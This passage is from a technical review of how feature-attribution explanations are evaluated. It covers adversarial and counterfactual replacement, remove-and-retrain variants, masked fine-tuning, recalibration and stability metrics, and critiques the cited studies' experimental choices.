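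Zhu and colleagues wait until the image is nearly realistic before using the classifier's gradient, because the gradient is meaningless while the image is mostly noise. They also acknowledge the danger to some extent. Part of their reason for not running the reverse test, which would keep only the unimportant features, is that the classifier term would amplify adversarial effects. The detector scores do not settle whether the images are adversarial, because the detector works from a classifier's outputs, and an adversarial image may produce ordinary outputs for the wrong class.

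The paper is also inconsistent on two details that matter here. The derivation takes the gradient from the model under test, but the experimental settings name a separate pretrained classifier. With a separate classifier, FUD would be less likely to fool the tested model, but it would remove the evidence that the other classifier uses. The second inconsistency is that the printed algorithm applies the classifier term in the early steps instead of the last ones.

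The tester could fairly easily test whether FUD has removed the evidence by giving the finished images to several classifiers that played no part in making them. If the evidence is gone, their confidence should fall as well. If only the tested classifier loses confidence, FUD has probably fooled it. A partial fall would be ambiguous, because adversarial changes sometimes work on more than one classifier.

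### Copying in adversarial values

AIM, the method of Hsieh and colleagues, explicitly uses an adversarial attack. The tester computes an adversarial version of the whole input by taking ten steps that increase the classifier's error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. To "remove" a feature, the tester replaces its value with the one from the adversarial version. The limit is just large enough that replacing every feature reduces the model's accuracy to about chance.

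Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with zeros and with their version of ROAD (interpolation) on images, audio and EEG recordings of brain activity. They ranked the attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant features first and once by removing the least relevant first, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. AIM gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. (Their detailed results give 31, 9 and 8.) AIM's lead comes mostly from audio and EEG. On ImageNet, interpolation gave the best agreement for all three models.

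Hsieh and colleagues point out that consistent rankings can still be wrong, so they also tested random attributions. These should give the same accuracy whether the tester starts replacing features from the top or the bottom of the ranking. The table shows the average gap between the two accuracies, as a share of the accuracy lost when every feature is replaced.

| Features | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
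|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG channels | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

AIM's gap is close to zero throughout, but so is the gap from replacing values with zeros on images and audio, where zeros supposedly do the most damage. A replacement that ruined every image equally would also produce no gap, so the accuracy loss under random removal is more informative. With zeros, removing random parts of an image caused an average of 76.3% of the total loss, and removing the parts that Grad-CAM ranked highest caused 76.2%, so Grad-CAM was indistinguishable from chance on this measure. The figures were 52.7% and 72.4% with AIM, and 53.5% and 80.0% with interpolation. Both are much better than zeros,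 and interpolation shows the larger difference between Grad-CAM and random removal.

Suppose the model is linear and the attack in AIM can move each feature by at most $\epsilon$. The attack lowers the output most by moving feature $i$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight $w_i$, so copying that value into the input lowers the output by $\epsilon|w_i|$. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. AIM therefore favours attributions that rank features by the absolute value of the slope, while setting features to zero favours attributions that measure contributions.

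Hsieh and colleagues' results look much like this. In four of the five audio and EEG settings, the top method under AIM was an unsigned version of the gradient or SmoothGrad. With zeros, a form of integrated gradients came first in three of the five. Hsieh and colleagues take the AIM results as a sign that the size of the slope better reflects what the model is sensitive to. That is reasonable, but a test based on adversarial changes measures sensitivity by design.

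AIM keeps every altered input close to the original, but that does not make it realistic, and Hsieh and colleagues do not report a test of realism. AIM also probably does not remove information, since the sheep is still clearly visible in an image that a classifier now gets wrong. AIM tests whether an attribution identifies the features through which an attacker can most easily mislead the model.

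### Rewriting text instead of deleting words

Most current language models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that this makes deletion particularly unsuitable for them. Unlike BERT, these models were trained on unbroken sentences, so a review with its key words deleted or replaced by mask tokens is unlike nearly all of their training data.

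One method replaces deletion with rewriting. A second language model, the editor, learns to reconstruct texts in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are hidden, given each text's label. In the test, the tester hides the 10% of tokens that the attribution scored highest, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the label that the tested model ranked second. If the tested model does not switch to that label, the tester hides another 10% and tries again, stopping at 50%. An attribution does well if the prediction switches after few tokens have been hidden.

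Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the rewritten texts were natural by measuring each one's probability under the tested model, Gemma-2b. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original film-review sentences in SST-2. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that were out-of-distribution, as a range over three attribution methods. They tested two versions of Gemma, one trained to follow instructions in general and one fine-tuned to classify these reviews.

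| Replacement | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased tokens | 19.9–81.4 | 0.3–2.3 |
| "Unknown" token | 97.3–99.8 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Tokens hidden from attention | 62.6–80.9 | 0–0.1 |
| Rewriting, two Pythia editors | 1.3–2.6 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Rewriting, GPT-J editor | 6.4–10.9 | 0.7–2.0 |

Rewriting clearly solves the problem of unnatural text for the instruction-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model seems hardly to have this problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text. Fine-tuning a model to output labels may instead make its probabilities a poor guide to whether a sentence is natural. This would help explain why texts full of mask tokens fail the check less often than the original sentences, 1% of which fail by definition.

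They then compared attribution methods on the fine-tuned model, using 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table shows the average percentage of tokens hidden with the smaller Pythia editor, where lower is better. IMDB contains longer film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories on four topics.

| Attribution method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
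| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

The simple gradient does well on film reviews, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP do no better than chance. This result may underrate integrated gradients, because the calculation used only five steps between the baseline and the input. On AG-News, no method is far from random. This is partly because the 50% limit means that every failure is recorded as 50%, however many more tokens the text would have needed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report that the ranking stays much the same whichever editor they use, but changes when they erase or mask tokens instead. They also find that the simple methods that work well on the fine-tuned model are generally less effective on the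 instruction-tuned one.

Cohen and colleagues published an inpainting test with the same design for images the following year. Both tests share the weakness of filling the gap with evidence for the second-choice label. If the editor replaces "sense" with "lack" in "a clear sense of purpose", the rating will probably fall. This shows that a word in that position can reverse the review, but not that "sense" was the reason for the original rating.

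## Can the model be prepared for the perturbed inputs?

A tester can keep the black patches and mask tokens and train the model on them, instead of looking for a more realistic replacement. The altered inputs are then no longer out-of-distribution, but training also changes the model, and the tester's explanation describes the model before that training.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It has four steps:

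1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels in each image, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for removal fractions from 10% to 90%, and again with randomly chosen pixels.

If an attribution method finds the important pixels, the new model should be less accurate than one trained on randomly altered images.

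The random removals showed how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to the network. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

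The main finding was that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

However, the retrained model may not use the same features as the original. Suppose the cold-store model uses only the first of its two identical thermometers. A correct attribution ranks that thermometer's reading first, so ROAR removes it. The new model learns to use the second thermometer, accuracy stays the same, and the correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant features can make a good attribution look bad. They argue that a drop in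 accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features mattered to the original model.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and a deliberately bad ranking listed the other 12 as most important. Removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy without retraining, but with retraining accuracy held until removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But their formula adds the same random disturbance, at different strengths, to all 16 features, so a least-squares model uses the 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. ROAR's result correctly shows that the label can be predicted without those 12 features, but it is incorrect for the original model, which did depend on them.

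### What the new model learns from the removal

A retrained model can also learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which also appears in ROAD, the interpolation method.

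In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues identify a problem with negative attributions. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and its raw scores for the two are equal until a patch of fur raises "cat" by 1 and "dog" by 2. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the fur correctly gets a negative attribution for "cat". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, which removes the fur from dog photographs but leaves it in cat photographs. The fur now appears only in cat photographs, so the retrained model can be very accurate even though the attributions were correct.

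Their remedy is to keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest, which should preserve accuracy if the attribution is good. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least compute, retrains only the network's last layer, on 10% of the training images. A companion test removes the features with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves for removal fractions from 10% to 90%, where a larger area is better.

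| Model and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| SwinT (a transformer), ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would outperform other methods, and they take the cases where it does as support for their test. When it did hardly better than random removal on SwinT, they suggested that the fault lay in integrated gradients, because of saturation or cancelling effects. Either could be the cause, but it is inconsistent to count a conflict with theory against ROAR in one case and against the attribution method in another.

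Keeping the top features doesn't stop the leak in the fur example either. Dog photographs keep their fur and cat photographs lose it, so fur identifies dogs. This time, the resulting accuracy counts in the attribution's favour. Freezing the hidden layers limits what the network can learn from such patterns, but the last layer can still learn to predict "dog" from fur.

### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

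Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR either deletes a pixel or leaves it intact, and a few intact pixels may be enough to identify the class. They built a dataset with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and found that the results of ROAR, and of ROAD with retraining, did not change as they mixed increasing noise into a correct attribution.

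GOAR subtracts a multiple of the attribution from the image, which shifts every pixel in proportion to its score. It then adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to bring the image back towards the data manifold. It trains a new classifier on the shifted images. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than a random one, because the new classifiers learned to recognise the subtracted patterns.

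On two tabular datasets with known correct attributions, GOAR's results correlated at 0.97 and 0.95 with how well each attribution method identified the truly important features. ROAR's correlated at −0.75 and −0.63. Some of GOAR's advantage may be built into this comparison, because the correct attributions came from interpretable models such as logistic regression, whose slopes are proportional to its weights. Moving an input a given distance changes its raw score most when the move is in the direction of those weights, so GOAR favours attributions that measure slopes.

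GOAR also keeps a running count, as the shifts get larger, of the images that at least one of its classifiers has misclassified. If ten classifiers each misclassified an independent 5% of images, the count would reach about 40% of images even if the shifts removed nothing. Park and colleagues include a random attribution for comparison, which makes this effect easier to detect.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

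ROAR trains a new network for every attribution method and removal fraction. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes one copy of the original model on inputs with random features removed, and uses that copy to test every method. The removed features don't depend on any attribution, so the copy can't learn to link the label to which features are missing. Comparing two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

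The copy is prepared only for the amount of removal it practised, which is at most 10% of the input by default. Ordinary fidelity tests often go far beyond that, because they remove either the whole explanation or everything else, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. F-Fidelity removes a random half of either part, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the whole input. For an explanation of $s$ features out of $n$, the numbers removed are

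$$\min\big(\tfrac{s}{2},\, \beta n\big) \ \text{from the explanation}, \qquad \min\big(\tfrac{n-s}{2},\, \beta n\big) \ \text{from the rest}.$$

With $\beta$ at 10%, the shares of the input that each test removes are:

| Explanation size | Ordinary test, explanation | Ordinary test, rest | F-Fidelity, explanation | F-Fidelity, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
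| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

In an ordinary test, a larger explanation can therefore produce a larger drop even if it is no better. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, blacking out a random 5% of pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 56.70%, and blacking out 10% lowered it to 41.81%. The fine-tuned copy stayed at about 73% throughout.

The size of the explanation still affects F-Fidelity, because a larger explanation can include more pixels that don't matter. Suppose 20% of the pixels matter and the attribution ranks them all first. If the explanation is that 20%, every removed pixel matters, but if it is 50%, only 40% of the removed pixels do. Zheng and colleagues use this to estimate how many features matter, by finding the size at which the score begins to fall. On coloured digits, the curves roughly showed the digit's true size, but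 they bent gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp bend.

The F-Fidelity paper tests whether its method ranks explanations correctly by replacing between 0% and 100% of one explanation with noise, in steps of 20%. If the original explanation is good, noisier versions should score worse. The table shows the rank correlation with the correct order when important pixels are removed from a ResNet's input. A value of −1 is a perfect ranking and +1 is exactly backwards. GradCAM and LayerCAM highlight broad regions instead of single pixels.

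| Data and explanation | Ordinary test | ROAR | Random part removed, original model | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

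In three of the five rows, removing a random part of the explanation gives a perfect ranking without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and the cap help for GradCAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, but they only partly recover the order. The ordinary test may rank these two backwards because noise breaks up their compact regions, and scattered black pixels disturb a convolutional network more than one black patch does. When the test removed the unimportant pixels instead, all four procedures recovered the order perfectly.

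On text, the ordinary test did almost as well as F-Fidelity. Masking 10% of the tokens in film reviews lowered one network's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%. Zheng and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring this drop first and using a simpler test if it is small.

The copy also behaves less like the original model as more of the input is removed during training. Copies trained with heavy masking kept an accuracy above 60% with half of the pixels removed, but they agreed with the original less often. This could matter in the thermometer example, because a model trained with readings missing at random will learn to use whichever thermometer is left, even if the original used only one. Testing its accuracy on complete inputs would not detect the change.

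### Making the prepared model the real one

This mismatch disappears if the prepared model is the one that people use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, propose making the preparation part of ordinary fine-tuning, and they tested this with RoBERTa on 16 text classification datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text in the other half. The earlier training by Hase and colleagues covered only heavy removal.

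A model trained this way has learned what to predict when little or none of the input is left. If two training runs previously produced models with different predictions for a lone mask token, this training would push both predictions toward the share of positive reviews in the data.

Random masks still differ from those an attribution produces. An attribution may remove every emotional word from a review and leave every "the", a pattern that random masking almost never creates. Madsen and colleagues therefore check the masked texts with a statistical test called MaSF:

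1. Mask the validation texts at random and record the range of values that each internal activation takes.
2. Mask a test text according to the attribution and calculate how unusual each activation is compared with those values.
3. Combine the results into one p-value for the text, and then one for the whole test set.

A low p-value is evidence that the masked texts are out of distribution, but as Madsen and colleagues point out, a high one doesn't prove that they are in distribution. The test can also miss differences that the activations don't show.

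They then mask the top-scored tokens step by step, recomputing the attribution each time so that a redundant word can move up the ranking once the word it duplicates is masked. An attribution counts as faithful only if performance falls below the level for random masking. Of the nine attribution methods tested, those that work by masking tokens became consistently more faithful on the prepared models. This is plausible because these methods also need sensible outputs for masked text, but they have the advantage of using the same perturbation as the test.

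### Correcting the probabilities

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) adjust the network's confidence without changing its weights. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs may be badly overconfident on photographs with black patches.

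The usual correction divides the raw class scores $z$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If two classes have raw scores that differ by 4, the higher one gets a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$ but only 0.73 at $T = 4$. The order of the classes stays the same.

The method, ReCalX, splits the range of removal fractions into equal intervals and fits a separate temperature for each. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples, perturbed ten times at each level, and chose the temperature that made the true labels most probable. The table shows the largest calibration error at any removal fraction on ImageNet, with removed pixels set to zero. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. SigLIP matches images to text labels.

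| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Fitting a temperature on intact images increased the vision transformer's worst error. Errors mostly grew with the removal fraction, but ResNet50's errors were largest at low fractions, so keeping the perturbation small would not have avoided the problem.

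Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence without helping it recognize the altered image. If ResNet-50 classifies a pattern of black patches as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX only lowers its confidence in that label. With two classes, ReCalX can't change which of two equally large removals lowers the probability more, because it applies the same temperature to both. It can change comparisons between removals of different sizes, which LIME and Shapley values combine into one score.

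The resulting explanations improved on the paper's measures. On an electricity price dataset, Decker and colleagues ranked the features by their average Shapley values, removed the top three and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original one. They removed the same columns from every row, so the pattern of removal could not reveal the label, but the retrained model could still use redundant features. On images, the corrected attributions also changed less when the input changed slightly.

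Their theoretical guarantee for single explanations is much weaker. It bounds the average squared difference between an explanation and its perfectly calibrated version by

$$2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error. At 95% probability the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound says nothing about them.

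### Which model, and how much removal?

| Method | Which model the test uses | Removal it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new network for each attribution method and fraction | 10–90%, one fraction per network |
| KAFT-C | The original hidden layers with a retrained last layer | 10–90%, one fraction per last layer |
| GOAR | A new network for each attribution method and shift | Shifts of increasing amplitude, not removal |
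| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy of the original | Up to 10% by default |
| Masked fine-tuning | The model in use, if it was fine-tuned this way | 0–100% |
| ReCalX | The original, with rescaled probabilities | All fractions, but only for confidence |

In ROAR, each point on the accuracy curve comes from a different network, so the curve doesn't show how any one model responds as features disappear. Masked fine-tuning is the best way to prepare a model for missing features and still test the model that people use, but someone has to choose it before the model goes into use. An auditor who receives a finished model has to compromise, because a copy prepared for more removal is less like the original.

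The auditor can at least measure that difference. Zheng and colleagues compared GradCAM maps from the original model and the fine-tuned copy on some photographs, and the maps highlighted similar regions. Agreement between the two models' attributions over a whole test set would be stronger evidence, particularly for inputs with redundant features, where fine-tuning with random masking is most likely to change which features the model uses.

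## How large a change should a stability test use?

Researchers use several formulas to score how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. All of them let the tester choose the size of the change, and that choice alone can turn a perfect score into a bad one.

### Stability formulas and the search radius

Let $E(x)$ be the explanation of input $x$, written as a list of attribution scores. The local Lipschitz estimate, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, looks for the worst case among all changes $\delta$ up to a chosen size $\epsilon$. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, write it in essentially this form:

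$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sup_{0 < \|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced alongside infidelity, leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|.$$

Both scores are zero if the explanation never changes within the radius $\epsilon$, and higher scores are worse.

For an explanation that changes smoothly, dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input removes the effect of the radius. The gradient of $f(x) = x^2$ is $2x$, so its max-sensitivity at radius $\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$, which a tester can make as small as they like by shrinking the radius. Its Lipschitz estimate is 2 at every radius.

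When the explanation jumps, dividing by the step length doesn't stop the score from depending on the radius. Take $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$, a unit found in many neural networks, at $x = 0.1$, and explain it by its gradient, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With a search radius of 0.05, the test covers only inputs between 0.05 and 0.15, where the gradient is always 1, so max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate are both 0. With a radius of 0.2, the search reaches negative inputs and the explanation changes by 1, so max-sensitivity is 1. The shortest step that reaches a negative input is just over 0.1 long, so the Lipschitz estimate approaches 1/0.1, or 10.

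Testers usually estimate these worst cases by trying random changes, which can miss them. At a radius of 0.2, a quarter of the possible inputs are negative. A tester who tries ten at random has about a 6% chance of finding no negative inputs, and would then again report a perfect score. With thousands of features, a random search can miss much more.

Chirag Agarwal and colleagues objected in 2022 that the Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves similarly on nearby inputs and ignores what happens inside it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, summarise the three alternatives that Agarwal's team proposed. The first, relative input stability, compares percentage changes:

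$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|,\ c \right)}.$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby input, the inner divisions are feature by feature, and $c$ is a small constant that stops the denominator from reaching zero. Relative representation stability divides by the change in the model's internal activations instead, and relative output stability divides by the change in the model's logits.

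In the example, crossing zero changes both the explanation and the input by about 100%, so relative input stability approaches 1 instead of 10. Percentages make features with different units comparable, but they exaggerate small changes near zero, where a move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. The output version doesn't penalize a large change in the explanation if the logits also change a lot. For all three versions, the tester still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood to search.

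The worst case may also be rare. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, average over ordinary changes instead, because they want to know how explanations behave under typical operating conditions. If $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the new ones, their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}.$$

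An ERI of 1 means the explanation does not change. In the example, with changes drawn evenly from the whole radius, ERI is 1 at a radius of 0.05, 0.80 at 0.2 and 0.69 at 1. The two worst-case scores stop rising beyond a radius of 0.1, but the average keeps getting worse as more of the neighbourhood lies below zero. With an ordinary distance, ERI also depends on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by 10 would lower the 0.80 to 0.29 without changing the explanation's stability.

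A change can also be too small. LIME and some versions of SHAP use random sampling, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Suppose this randomness alone moves an explanation by 0.02. If the tester changes the input by 0.001, the Lipschitz ratio is at least 20, even though the input change didn't cause that movement.

Conti and colleagues measured this randomness without perturbing the inputs. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets and checked how many of the top-ranked features had clearly separated scores. SHAP was nearly deterministic on two of the datasets, while LIME's rankings were generally less reliable. Rerunning the explanation on the unchanged input is an easy way to find the smallest perturbation whose effect a test can detect.

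### What recent studies count as small

Four studies from 2026 show how little agreement there is about a suitable size.

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained models to detect attacks in the network traffic of internet-connected devices, then added noise to nine continuous measurements. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 times each feature's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values). In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) ranked EEG features used to classify dementia and added noise of 1–5% of each feature's standard deviation. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added noise proportional to each feature's value to data about customers, borrowers and employees. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested image classifiers with several perturbations,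 including noise of 0.15 per pixel.

| Study | Data | Size of the noise | In standard deviations of the feature | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolay | Network traffic | 0.01 of the interquartile range, also 0.005 and 0.02 | about 0.013 at the main setting | none |
| Sengupta and colleagues | EEG | 1–5% of the standard deviation | 0.01–0.05 | a general concern about sensitivity to noise |
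| Văduva and colleagues | Business records | a fixed share of the feature's value | varies | ordinary errors in business data |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Photographs | 0.15, with pixels from 0 to 1 | about 0.65 | camera noise in low light |

The fourth column is a rough conversion that assumes a bell-shaped distribution for the network features and a standard deviation of about 0.23 for ImageNet pixels. On this scale, the noise in the photographs is about fifty times as large as the noise in the network data. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because an image classifier can average out independent noise over many pixels.

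Small noise can noticeably change an explanation. Tolay explained each prediction with TreeSHAP, a fast way of computing Shapley values for models built from decision trees. With XGBoost, one of the three tree models, the median overlap between the top five features before and after the noise was 0.667. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so four shared features give 4/6. The noise therefore typically replaced one of the top five features. TreeSHAP scores stay constant until a value crosses one of the trees' thresholds and then jump, so even a tiny step can change them if a threshold is close.

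Tolay also applied one noise scale to very different inputs. About 95% of the records used to set the scale were attacks, so "0.01 of the interquartile range" mostly means 0.01 of the spread of attack traffic. In all three models, explanations changed more in size for attacks than for normal traffic. This could be because of how the models treat attacks, or because the same noise disturbs one kind of traffic more than the other.

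The EEG test is easier to pass than its noise level suggests. Its scores describe how a feature relates to the model's output over a whole dataset, so random errors in individual recordings largely cancel. Sengupta and colleagues also report that 95% of the perturbed EEG results fell below a 95th-percentile threshold. If they calculated the threshold from those same results, about 95% would fall below it however unstable the scores were.

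Văduva and colleagues give the most practical reason for their choice. A customer's recorded income may be off by a few percent because of rounding, a count of credit enquiries may lag by one, and an employee's length of service may depend on the reporting date. They therefore add noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon|x_j|$ to each numerical feature $x_j$, or $\varepsilon$ if the value is zero. They then compute the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) from $K$ noisy copies $x'_k$:

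$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|E_j(x) - E_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|E_j(x)|}\right).$$

The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank in the original explanation, so changes to the highest-ranked features count most. Suppose three features have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If noise lowers the first score by 0.1, CIES is 0.81, but if it lowers the third by the same amount, CIES is 0.94.

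Proportional noise suits income but not the number of credit enquiries. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the noise has a standard deviation of $1,500 for an income of $30,000, but only 0.1 for a person with two enquiries. An error of one enquiry, the kind Văduva and colleagues want to imitate, would then be ten standard deviations away and practically never occur in the test. For counts, adding or subtracting one would imitate such errors better.

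They also prove a lower bound on CIES that falls linearly as the noise level rises, provided the explanation has a finite Lipschitz constant near the input. The bound is of little use for the tree-based models in their experiments, because the SHAP values of these models jump at thresholds. At the same noise level, an input just beside a threshold can have a very low CIES while another input scores 1.

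### When the decision changes

If a small change turns a prediction from "cow" into "sheep", the two attributions explain different outputs and should differ, so the difference is not a flaw in the explanation method.

A linear credit model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model approves applicants whose total score is above zero, and the tester always explains the decision the applicant received. Each feature's contribution to "approve" is the negative of its contribution to "reject". For an applicant just above the threshold, a trivial drop in income reverses the decision and therefore the sign of every contribution. The explanation seems to have changed completely, though the model still uses every feature the same way.

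Filtering by unchanged prediction excludes these cases. The tester perturbs each input, keeps the pair only if the model still predicts the original class, and compares explanations only within the pairs that remain. For a perturbation $\tau$ applied to a dataset $D$, the retention rate is

$$\frac{\big|\{x \in D : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x))\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that most earlier stability measures skip this step. They note that Quantus, a widely used toolkit for testing explanations, assumes that the output stays the same but doesn't enforce it. The CIES formula also includes every noisy copy, regardless of the model's output for that copy.

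A prediction can keep its class while the model's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.51, so Tolay also required the confidence to change by no more than 0.05. Tolay generated ten noisy copies of each of 100 network records and kept up to five that passed. With XGBoost at the main noise level, 463 of a possible 500 copies were kept, and two records had no copy that passed. Even noise of 0.01 times the interquartile range can be too large for an input near a decision boundary.

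*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same expectation in a questionnaire about image classifiers. Two of the six questions showed people a perturbed image and asked how much the explanation had changed. One used correct predictions and light perturbations, and a small change counted in the explanation's favour. The other used wrong predictions and strong perturbations, and a large change counted in its favour.

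The 24 participants generally preferred heatmaps to explanations based on named concepts, except on the question with strong perturbations. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that laying a heatmap over a photograph makes changes to the heatmap harder to see. If so, heatmaps also had an undeserved advantage on the question with light perturbations. Light perturbations always came with correct predictions and strong ones with wrong predictions, so the ratings can't separate the effect of perturbation size from the effect of a wrong prediction. Separating the two would require strong perturbations that leave the prediction correct and light ones that change it.

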